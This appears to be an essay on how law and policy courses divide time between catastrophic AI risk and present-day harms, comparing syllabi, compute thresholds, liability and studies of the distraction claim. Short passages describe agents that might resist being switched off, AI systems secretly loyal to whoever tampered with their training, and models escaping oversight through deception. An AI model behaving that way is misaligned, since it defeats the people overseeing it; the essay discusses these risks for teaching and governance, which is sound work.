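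AI agents are hard to supervise because they can work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. People also use them for tasks that the agents do better, which makes human supervisors poor judges of the work. Other AI systems could supervise them, but those systems can fail in the same ways. Penalties have little effect on something that doesn't value money, freedom or its reputation. A user can switch an agent off, but that may be costly once a business depends on it, and some agents might be able to resist.

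Kolt proposes that AI agents carry identifiers and log what they do, and that auditors get access to the underlying models. He warns against copying agency law too closely. A principal is less likely to be liable for an agent it doesn't control, so a company could reduce its liability by controlling its AI agents less. To make liability clearer, he would divide it according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

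Students would have to work out most of the drawbacks for themselves. A complete log of what an AI agent does for someone is also a detailed record of that person's life, so logging to guard against loss of control could create a privacy problem. Kolt thinks limiting liability to foreseeable harm may not suit systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. Students could object that without this limit, a small firm could hardly know what it was risking.

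Outsiders, including auditors, have had little information about the safety of AI agents. In *Challenges in Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) describes a public database he helped build, which covers 67 agents. Fewer than 20% of the developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported an external safety evaluation. These figures are from early 2025, so a class would benefit from looking for newer ones.

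*How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further, arguing that the law will need the option of holding AI agents accountable, alongside or instead of the people behind them. Courts would first have to tell one agent from another and establish that each has stable goals. Kolt's point about pay is a problem for this idea, because the law can't threaten an agent that has nothing to lose, and giving it something to lose may make it serve people less faithfully. The argument would make a good seminar topic, but probably shouldn't be the first class for students who haven't studied liability.

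### Weapons uplift and the choice of threshold

Teaching about weapons uplift involves a more practical difficulty. A government that wants extra safeguards on dangerous AI models needs a way to identify them, preferably before anyone has used them to make a weapon. It could test what a model can do or measure the computing power used to train it.

Several AI companies take the first approach by using capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Each company describes in advance an ability that would make a model too dangerous for its normal safeguards, tests each new model for that ability, and promises to add protection or delay release if the model has it. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biology at meaningful help that would let someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measured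 this help against the tools available in 2021.

A capability threshold measures something close to the actual danger, but testing for it is hard. A model might answer written questions about viruses well and still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. It might also do badly because the testers asked in the wrong way. A voluntary framework is also weak as governance, because the company writes the threshold, runs many of the tests and decides what to do about the results. Calo argues that companies face no tangible penalty for changing their ethical standards, and the same is true here unless a contract or statute makes the framework binding.

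Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. For a language model, a common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations, so the presumption would apply to this model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10^26 operations, and this model would have been below that threshold.

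In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend using compute as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. More compute has generally meant more capable models. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it against records of computer use. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect small firms or most university researchers. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and they would base decisions about safeguards on tests and risk assessments.

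The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds, in the form governments had adopted, would probably fail to reduce risk. She thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to work. Better data and training methods let smaller models overtake larger ones, and a model can also improve by using more computing power after training, when it answers a question. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data as the example above would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations and fall below both thresholds. If its developer had trained it on the larger model's answers, it might have many of the same abilities.

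Weil has a similar reason for not taxing models by size. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, but two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how carefully their developers made them.

Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker less than their papers' titles suggest. None of them thinks compute measures danger directly, but they differ over whether an early, rough warning is worth having. Heim and Koessler have the better case if regulators use the threshold only to require a notification, because a false alarm then creates just some paperwork. Hooker's objection becomes much more serious if companies and officials start to treat every model below the threshold as safe.

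A general compute threshold can miss models that provide weapons uplift, because a small model trained on biological data could be dangerous even if it has little general ability. Biden's order dealt with this by setting a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but also more ordinary medical research.

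Students could apply the test to a reporting rule. A developer that crosses the compute threshold notifies the European Commission's AI Office, which has legal powers to ask for more information. The developer pays for the paperwork and perhaps for extra tests. The rule fails if someone builds a dangerous model with less compute, or if nobody at the office can understand the test results. A class could then redraft the rule so that either high compute or a worrying test result triggers a review. Persily and colleagues assign two papers on thresholds at Stanford that students could use for this exercise, but the syllabus doesn't show whether they do one.

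Liability could back up a threshold in some cases. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it published a model that terrorists modified to build a bioweapon. He thinks the chain of causes would be too long for a court to hold Meta liable if the published model helped Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI hurried in response, and OpenAI's next system caused the harm. For such risks, he accepts that published models may need direct regulation.

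### Two meanings of power concentration

The public syllabi that cover power concentration tend to teach it as antitrust or as a threat to democracy, but there are too few to show what most courses do. Persily and colleagues treat it mainly as a question of competition. The spring 2026 *Course Schedule* has separate sessions called "Democracy & AI" and "Authoritarianism and AI", in different units of the course. Its business unit covers finance and the replacement of workers, and has no session named after competition.

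In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman divide the industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing to AI models and the applications built on them, and argue that several layers have very few suppliers. A company that controls one layer can favour its own business in the next. For example, a cloud provider with its own AI model could charge a rival model-maker more for computing power.

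The proposed remedies are tools that US law has long used for railways, telephone networks and other essential services. A structural separation rule could stop a cloud provider from owning an AI developer. A non-discrimination rule could require the provider to serve competitors on equal terms, and under a public option the government could offer computing power itself. These proposals easily pass the test because Congress or a regulator can adopt them, companies lose some of the benefits of combining businesses, and they would likely fail through regulated firms capturing the regulator or finding a way round the rules.

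However, competition wouldn't necessarily stop a government from using AI against its own citizens. Ten companies could compete fairly to sell surveillance software to the same police force, and that might lower the price.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. AI systems could be secretly loyal to someone who interfered with their training. A small group could get exclusive access to AI capable of planning a coup. The proposed remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions.

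This work has the opposite gap, in that it overlooks how companies can gain a great deal of political power without a coup, for instance if a government comes to depend on one supplier and can't risk offending it. Narechania and Sitaraman's tools address that dependence directly. The coup argument also depends on AI systems that can replace large parts of an army or civil service, while a cloud provider can overcharge its rivals with today's technology.

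An invented case could help a class bring the two together. A president orders the interior ministry to buy an AI system that will direct the national police, and the only capable supplier is a company whose owner supports the president. The legislature could forbid spending on any police system that one official can command alone, and require an independent audit before each major update. These rules would slow decisions in a real emergency and create a risk that the system refuses a lawful order. They could also fail if the auditors miss a hidden loyalty in the system, or if a president who is ready to seize power ignores the law. Antitrust law might give the police a choice of suppliers, but the country would still need rules about who can command the system.

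The case also shows students that AI safety requires more than obedience. Kolt criticises the aim of making an AI agent loyal to a single person, because that person could instruct it to harm others. A police system could do exactly what the president wanted, with no loss of control, and still help him end an elected government.

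## Whether the balance has shifted since 2023

Weil's liability proposal, the EU's compute threshold and the research on AI-enabled coups all date from 2023 or later, so teachers could not have assigned them in 2022. Since then, law schools have also started courses that deal largely with catastrophic risk, such as Lessig and Goldsmith's at Harvard. Law students as a whole therefore very probably spend more hours on the subject than they used to.

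More teaching about catastrophic risk doesn't mean that the subject gets a larger share of class hours. Suppose law schools held 100 classes on AI in 2022, two of them on catastrophic risk, and 3,000 in 2026, with 60 on catastrophic risk. In this invented example, teaching about catastrophic risk grows thirtyfold, but its share is 2% in both years. Schools did add courses on present-day harms over the same period, including the one at Santa Clara.

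Nobody seems to have measured the balance between catastrophic risk and present-day harms across law and policy schools, and existing surveys of syllabi mostly cover other kinds of courses. A few teachers have published syllabi for the same course in different years. The fullest set, from George Mason, suggests a small shift towards present-day harms.

### Surveys of ethics and computing courses

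Researchers were already surveying technology ethics syllabi before ChatGPT came out. *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2020) sorted the contents of 115 university courses into topics. The courses varied widely, and common topics included law and policy, privacy, and inequality. *More Than "If Time Allows"* (2020), by the same researchers, identified the ethical topics in syllabi for 31 AI ethics courses and 20 technical AI courses in the United States. Bias was a common topic in the ethics courses.

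*Get out of the BAG!* (Javed et al., 2022) used software to find groups of words that tend to appear together in material from 166 courses, most of them North American. It concluded that universities tend to teach how to build AI and how to govern it in different departments. Few of the courses were in law departments, and the method can miss rare subjects. If only five of the 166 courses mentioned superintelligence, for example, the software might fold those mentions into a larger group of words about ethics.

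Hooper and Lunn compared 45 syllabi from before and after ChatGPT's release. This comparison is suited to measuring change, but the sample is small. If the syllabi were split evenly between the two periods, a single course would change a topic's share in either period by more than four percentage points.

Two later studies are less directly about law schools. A 2025 study of Indian syllabi found substantive AI ethics content in only 75 of 3,395, or about 2%. In *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, a language model scored 24 syllabi against criteria about justice while playing four roles, including an instructor and a department chair. That method can assess how well a fairness course deals with justice, but it can't measure how much time law schools give to weapons.

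None of the six studies seems to have given catastrophic risk a category of its own. A class on human extinction would have gone under a broader heading, such as philosophy or AI in general, so it can't be separated out from the published totals. Comparing the 2020 surveys with the later ones wouldn't show whether the balance has shifted, because the researchers chose different kinds of course in different countries, and that choice could explain any difference in the results.

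### George Mason's course over three years

The best available comparison is between the spring 2024, 2025 and 2026 syllabi for The Emerging Law of Artificial Intelligence at George Mason. The 2024 syllabus lists Jaffer as the only instructor, and the later two list both Jaffer and Ferraro. Each version has 13 weekly two-hour classes, so the totals are easy to compare.

| Subject of class | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
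|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to AI and policy | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Intellectual property | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Present-day harms | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| National security, including weapons uplift | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI in war | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Regulation and voluntary rules | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AI in legal education and practice | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In 2026, Ferraro and Jaffer added a class on present-day harms to their course and left its coverage of weapons uplift unchanged. They merged the two introductory classes and dropped the one on legal practice, which made room for a third class on "alleged AI harms" and a third on intellectual property.

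The first row on harms needs a caveat, because in 2024 one of the two classes covered bias and jobs and the other covered cybersecurity and privacy. By 2025 cybersecurity had moved to the national security class, where it shared two hours with weapons and disinformation. Someone who counts cyberattacks as catastrophic could therefore say that catastrophic risk gained class time in 2025, though the time for weapons may have shrunk because the class had to fit in a new subject.

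The next table counts the readings only for the classes on particular harms and on war, so it leaves out the statutes and orders that students read in the classes on regulation. It also leaves out the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2024 reading that deals with both privacy and discrimination.

| Subject of required reading | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | 3 | 1 |
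| Privacy and facial recognition | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fake or abusive sexual images | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Chatbots that harm users | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Defamation and use of a person's likeness | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Jobs | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Disinformation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| War | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The first six rows add up to 7 readings in 2024, 11 in 2025 and 13 in 2026. The number of readings on weapons fell from 3 to 2. Neither change is large for a course with dozens of readings, but both shift the balance in the same direction.

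Weapons reading fell more steeply when measured in pages. In 2024 students read 24 pages of a report on arms control by a State Department advisory board and about 18 pages on AI and biology from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. In 2025 Ferraro and Jaffer replaced both with 19 pages of a Department of Homeland Security report, and in 2026 they cut that to 12. These counts leave out President Biden's 2023 executive order, because students read the same few sections of it in all three years. The Homeland Security report deals more directly with how AI could help someone make these weapons, so the drop from about 42 pages to 12 may overstate what students lost.

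The number of readings on a topic can be misleading, as the readings on discrimination show. In 2024 there were three: an IBM article, a McKinsey article and a business school article about how anti-discrimination measures can make bias worse. None was a legal document. The only reading in 2026 is a federal court's ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*, and ten pages of that ruling are probably more useful to a law student than the three articles.

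As cases moved through the courts, the readings on other present-day topics changed in the same way. In 2025 students read the complaint in *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT had falsely stated that he embezzled money. The 2026 class read the order that decided the case for OpenAI. A complaint about a Character.AI chatbot was also replaced by a judge's order in a similar case.

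| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main additions | A class on state laws, lawsuits over chatbots and fake nude images, the Homeland Security report on weapons | A third class on harms, a second class on state laws, California's SB 53, Anthropic's report on cyber espionage |
| Main losses | Readings on jobs, the arms control and biology reports | A statement on extinction, the Bletchley Declaration, voluntary company commitments, the class on legal practice |

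In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many AI researchers and company leaders signed it. That November, governments at the UK's AI summit acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Students read both documents in 2024 and 2025.

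SB 53 partly makes up for these losses. It is binding law, so it gives students definitions and duties to analyse, which neither document did. But the statement was the only reading in the course devoted to extinction, so existential risk seems to have lost its place in 2026, while the wider subject of catastrophic risk gained a statute. The loss may have been small in practice, because the statement is one sentence long and a class could have spent a minute on it or an hour.

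No year's syllabus gives much space to loss of control. For the national security class, students read parts of Biden's order, including a definition of powerful models that covers those able to escape human oversight through deception. For the class on war, all three syllabi include "The Killer AI That Wasn't", an article about an Air Force colonel's account of a simulated drone that turned on its operator. The simulation never took place. Each year's learning outcomes also mention technologies that outperform humans or approach artificial general intelligence, but no class has had that subject in its title.

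Ferraro and Jaffer still assigned parts of Biden's order in their course in 2026, although President Trump had revoked it the day before the first class of spring 2025. For the class on federal regulation, they cut the assignment from sections 4.2 through 4.8 to section 4.2 alone, which covers safety and reporting rules for powerful models. That removed section 4.4, on AI and weapons of mass destruction.

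Ferraro and Jaffer don't explain any of these changes in the syllabi. One possible reason the 2025 syllabus includes more lawsuits is that Ferraro had become a named instructor, though the 2024 list already included several of his articles. Another is that there were more lawsuits to assign.

### Ten simulated cases at Suffolk, then six

Colarusso first taught his simulation course at Suffolk in autumn 2024. Students simulated ten cases based on real lawsuits, all concerning harms alleged to have already happened. Five were mainly about copyright in the material used to train AI. The others were *Walters*, *Mobley*, a claim that landlords had fixed rents through shared software, a suit over a Tesla driver's death, and California's case against websites that make fake nude images of women and girls.

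According to the timetable, each two-hour class had four slots of about half an hour. Each case used one slot for an introduction, one for motions, one for the trial and one for the appeal. Over 13 weeks, the cases took up 40 of the 52 slots, ordinary lectures and discussion took six, and debates on AI bills took the other six.

Catastrophic risk could most easily have come up in those debates. Colarusso listed four possible topics, including California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against disasters such as attacks with weapons of mass destruction. The other three were parts of the EU's AI Act and two measures against the unauthorised imitation of people's voices and likenesses. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, seven weeks before the first debate, but a class could still have debated it. Colarusso planned to announce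 each bill a week ahead. If every debate had been about SB 1047, it would have taken up about 12% of the course, but it may not have been debated at all.

Assessment was more flexible. A memo to a legislator counted for 60% of the grade, and students could write it about one of the bills debated in class or, with permission, another bill. A student could therefore have earned most of the grade by analysing a bill on frontier AI, even though the ten weeks of cases covered other topics.

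By 2026 Colarusso had reduced the ten cases to six and added a section on how students would draft legislation. If each case still takes about two hours, the cut frees eight of the course's 26 hours. More time on legislation would make it easier to discuss harms that have no plaintiff yet. But students could just as well spend that time on a bill about fake images, so the change in format is weak evidence of whether the balance has shifted.

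Both versions list understanding the roots and dangers of algorithmic bias as a goal. The 2026 version adds a goal about legal skills, from motions to drafting. It also gives examples of the "big questions" that students should form a view on, which concern authorship, intelligence and the value of creative work. Colarusso seems to have moved the course towards legal practice more than towards either kind of harm.

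### Courses from a single year

*Artificial Intelligence, Law, & Public Policy* (Henderson, 2024) lists 12 meetings for Henderson's Princeton course in autumn 2024. Most applied existing law to AI. None was about loss of control, and only the national security meeting had a title that suggested catastrophic risk.

Even that class required little reading on the subject. Of the four assigned items, two are about protecting Americans' personal data from foreign governments or other threats, and one criticises the exemptions that security agencies get from AI rules. Only Biden's order covers weapons uplift. The most directly relevant reading was an optional study by RAND, a research organisation, in which teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The study was one of the few experiments on the subject,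 and it should have lowered students' estimate of the risk from the models of 2023.

Henderson covered other parts of catastrophic risk under ordinary legal topics. For the class on tort law, he required a RAND guide to liability for large-scale damage from AI, which partly overlaps with Weil's work. For the class on antitrust and labour, he asked students whether anyone should try to limit the concentration of power as automation increases, and which tools could do so.

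Yale's *CPSC 310* (Feigenbaum and Monteiro, 2025) went further in the other direction. It had 24 lectures, with four on background, six on privacy, six on online platforms and eight on AI governance. The course belongs to the computer science department and has a programming prerequisite, but Monteiro teaches at Yale's law school and its school of global affairs. No reading has a title about catastrophic risk. The closest is a paper on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers, in the series *Key Concepts in AI Safety*.

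The AI governance lectures cover discrimination, transparency, insurance and antitrust, among other topics. For the last lecture, "What's been happening, and what's next?", Feigenbaum and Monteiro assigned one article about copyright. They may have discussed other topics in class, but the 2025 syllabus shows that a university could run a substantial set of lectures on AI governance two years after the extinction statement without assigning anything obviously about extinction.

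Jack Reilly's spring 2026 course has one class on singularities, existential risk and AGI. The Princeton course in 2024 and the Yale course in 2025 had no class on existential risk. These are different courses by different teachers, so they do not show a trend. Other examples would suggest a different pattern. Salib's sample syllabus for autumn 2026 gives AI catastrophe six of 18 classes, while Harvard Law School's description of a spring 2027 seminar lists comparative governance, the use of AI by courts and lawyers, and the updating of existing laws, but does not mention catastrophe.

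Courses taught in the same year therefore differ from one another far more than the George Mason course has changed in three years. Comparing a few courses from 2022 with a few from 2026 could show a shift in either direction, depending on which courses are chosen. Following the same courses over time avoids this problem, but only a few teachers leave their old syllabi online.

### What happened in 2023

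There is good reason to look for a shift in 2023, when the extinction statement, Biden's order and the Bletchley summit brought catastrophic risk into official policy within six months. But the George Mason reading lists also include several events from that year that gave teachers new material on present-day harms.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| May 30 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction | Catastrophic |
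| August 6 | The *New York Times* reports the arrest of a pregnant woman after a false facial recognition match | Present-day |
| September 12 | Eight more AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House | Both |
| October 30 | President Biden signs his executive order on AI | Both |
| November 1 | Governments issue the Bletchley Declaration | Mainly catastrophic |
| December 9 | EU negotiators announce a deal on the AI Act | Both |
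| December 19 | The Federal Trade Commission announces its ban on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition | Present-day |
| December 27 | The *New York Times* sues Microsoft and OpenAI | Copyright |

These events affected what students read. By a simple count, about four-fifths of the items on Jaffer's 2024 list date from 2023, including the Bletchley Declaration, which did not exist a year earlier. But new readings don't necessarily change how a teacher divides class time between catastrophic risk and present-day harms. If a teacher replaces a 2019 article on killer robots with the extinction statement, the syllabus is more up to date but the balance is the same.

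Showing that the events of 2023 changed the balance would require syllabi from before that year. The George Mason series starts in January 2024, after every event in the table, and the Suffolk course started that autumn. Any jump caused by those events would already be in the first syllabus of each series, so these courses can only show later changes.

Some academics were already discussing advanced AI before 2023, including Calo in his 2017 article and Walsh in his course at Fordham, so at least some teachers knew of the subject before the extinction statement. These two examples don't show how common such discussion was.

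The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 makes it harder to isolate a cause, because it increased interest in AI generally. A dean who added an AI course in 2024 may have been responding to students who used ChatGPT, to lawyers who were starting to use it, or to the warnings about extinction, and the date of the course doesn't show which.

An instructor's own explanation for a change is better evidence of its cause than the date. Frazier gave ChatGPT's rapid spread as a reason for his template, so a recent event contributed to his course on catastrophic risk. Ferraro and Jaffer give no such explanation for the third class on alleged harms or the removal of the extinction statement. Both changes came after Trump replaced Biden's AI policy and courts ruled in several of the lawsuits. Either development, or a wish to shorten the reading list, might have influenced them.

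A better test would compare courses that the same people taught in, say, 2021, 2024 and 2026. If most of them gave more time to catastrophic risk after 2023, while courses on other new technologies, such as gene editing, gave no more time to disasters than before, the events of 2023 would be a plausible cause. Teachers could help by posting their old syllabi online with a sentence on why they changed them.

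### The growth of training in AI tools

Much of the new AI teaching in law schools is about neither catastrophic risk nor present-day harms. According to Fisch, Suffolk has put AI training into its core first-year curriculum, so every new student gets it. The George Mason course takes between 10 and 20 students a year. A small change to a first-year requirement would therefore affect more people than if Ferraro and Jaffer doubled the time they give to weapons.

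Other schools teach the tools through electives. Roger Williams University School of Law's *Open Enrollment Perspectives Courses* (2025) lists a beginner's class for spring 2026 on how generative AI works for lawyers and how it can "fail miserably". Students try several tools and relate the results to a lawyer's duty of competence. Boston University's *Artificial Intelligence in Practice* is a one-credit seminar in which guests from law firms, government and the courts discuss how AI is changing research, drafting and litigation.

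Schools also use AI to teach older skills. The ABA Journal describes a simulator at Stanford for practising with difficult lawyers, including ones who bluff. Law firms were already using it to train new associates while the law school worked out how to bring it into classes. Ma, who works with the school's committee on AI and education, says the simulator's mistakes can even be useful, because a system that misreads facts behaves a bit like an awkward opponent. Students could learn a good deal about negotiation from the simulator without learning anything about AI policy.

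Tool training and AI law often share a course, which makes it harder to say how much has been added to each. Boston University's *Artificial Intelligence Law* covers liability, privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, and is also a practical introduction to working with AI. Colarusso's 2024 course had ten weekly assignments in which students built and used AI tools. A student who caught the AI in a false statement about a case earned an advantage in the next simulation. By contrast, the description of *The Law of Artificial Intelligence* at the University of Texas School of Law centres on consumer protection, competition and the moderation of online content.

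Growth in tool training reduces the share of AI teaching spent on both kinds of harm but doesn't change the balance between them. At George Mason in 2026, present-day harms had six of 26 hours and the national security class, which includes weapons, had two. If every student there also had to take ten hours of training in AI tools, the share for present-day harms would fall from 23% of all AI teaching to 17%, and the share for the national security class from 8% to 6%, but the ratio would still be three to one. A student who takes only the required training may learn about few harms beyond invented citations and leaked client secrets.

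## Whether time given to one kind of harm is taken from the other

Required training in AI tools takes up AI teaching time that could go to either kind of harm. Some academics think attention to catastrophic risk comes at the expense of present-day harms. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, made an early version of this claim when she called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Baum, 2016). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who told *El País* in 2024 that putting all the focus on existential threats takes it away from "things that are really important right now".

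The distraction claim is that present-day harms get less attention than they would if people talked less about an AI catastrophe. This can be true even while attention to those harms is growing. If newspapers published 100 articles on biased software last year and 150 this year, they might have published 200 this year if they hadn't also run stories about extinction.

It also matters whether the claim concerns what the public worries about, how legislators spend their time, or how teachers use class hours.

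### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited all of them through Prolific, a website that finds people for research surveys, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

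Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would react to the content and not the tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If existential headlines distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate those harms lower.

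| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
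| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance, so the p-values need adjusting.

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly misses that threshold and didn't recur in Study 3. Calculating back from the unadjusted p-value of 0.45 gives a probable range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the true effect in Study 3, so a fall of 0.42 there is unlikely. Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

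Participants read five headlines once, so the experiments can't rule out a slower effect from reading the news for three years. The rating scales also let people give both kinds of harm a 10. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings too, which would force a choice, but the effects they report in the article are for ratings. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. That is more careful than the article's title, and much more careful than the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

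As of autumn 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication. A review from September, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), still treats the question as contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the opposing view that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) studied a setting closer to a classroom, a public event at Harvard. Among 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The audience was already alarmed, though, and the published measures are about existential risk, so they can't show whether anyone became less worried about bias.

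Stories about extinction might also be too rare to displace much coverage of other harms. In one of the world regions that *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compares, 50.9% of the news articles covered societal risks from AI and 6.7% covered existential ones. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied 74 Swedish opinion pieces on AI published up to October 2023. They found growing emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, a period that includes the extinction statement. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how to mobilise the public, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on extinction haven't produced lasting engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs or mental health.

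### Legislators' attention

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. However, the committee that reached this conclusion did not rule out catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues break the claim down into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each one, they ask whether the effect is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present-day harms. They find little support for most of this. California's governor vetoed SB 1047,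 the bill on catastrophic risk, but signed several bills on deepfakes, and President Biden's 2023 order covered bias, fraud and jobs as well as dangerous models.

These examples are weaker than they look. Legislators, their staff and lobbyists spent months on SB 1047, and the veto didn't give anyone that time back. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, which can't show how much it would have grown otherwise. (One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.)

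Better evidence comes from *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of reports by AI committees in 18 US states. Discrimination came up in 61% of the reports and privacy in 44%. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came up in 16% according to a table and 13% according to the text. The table is probably right, since three reports out of 18 would be about 17%. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing goals of its own. Most of these committees left out catastrophic risks, so those risks are unlikely to have displaced discussion of discrimination.

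If anything took space from present-day harms in those reports, it was probably attention to AI's benefits. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees discussed benefits in much more depth than risks, and mentioned no risks at all when discussing agriculture.

Congress may be different, because a hearing has a limited number of hours and witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. One hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, and none had extinction in its title. Leach's main worry is that most of the witnesses represented the technology industry. Replacing a hearing on extinction with one on hiring software wouldn't help rejected applicants much if only the companies that sell the software were invited to testify.

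A narrow definition of "AI safety" could also distract from present-day harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if people used the term to mean only the prevention of catastrophes. Officials seeking advice on safety would then leave out experts on present-day harms, and research on current systems would count as safety research only if it also reduced catastrophic risk. A university could make the same mistake with a course called "AI Safety" if the title led the teacher to drop discrimination without comparing it with catastrophic risk.

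### Two more sessions in a course of 20

Evidence about public worry isn't enough to decide how a teacher should fill a syllabus. Someone who reads about extinction can worry more about it without worrying less about bias, but a course of 20 sessions has a fixed amount of time. Students who lose two classes on privacy might care about privacy as much as before, but they will know less privacy law.

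Suppose a course has six sessions on present-day harms, two on catastrophic risk and 12 on other subjects, such as copyright, computer chips and how language models work. To add two more on catastrophic risk, the teacher has to cut two other sessions.

| What the teacher cuts | Present-day harms | Catastrophic risk | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original course) | 6 | 2 | 12 |
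| Two sessions on present-day harms | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| One on present-day harms, one on another subject | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Two sessions on other subjects | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The teacher has to cut two sessions, but both will be on present-day harms only if the teacher chooses those. A teacher who picked two at random from the 18 sessions that aren't about catastrophic risk would cut an average of two-thirds of a session on present-day harms (2 × 6/18). The same arithmetic applies when a teacher adds sessions on present-day harms. At George Mason, for example, Ferraro and Jaffer's third class on present-day harms did not replace the one on national security.

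The distraction claim is therefore most plausible for courses that cover only these two kinds of harm. A 12-week seminar with six classes on each can't add a class on one without losing a class on the other. At Stanford, by contrast, most of the 20 lectures were on other subjects.

A school can also add a separate elective on catastrophic risk, as Harvard did, without taking sessions from its existing courses. But each student who takes it gives up another elective, and someone has to teach it.

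### One legal question, two AI systems

Teachers can reduce the conflict by organising some sessions around a legal question that both kinds of harm raise. Auditing works well because legislators who want outside checks on AI have to answer much the same questions whatever the system does: who picks the auditor, what the auditor may inspect, and whether a company that passed an audit can still be liable.

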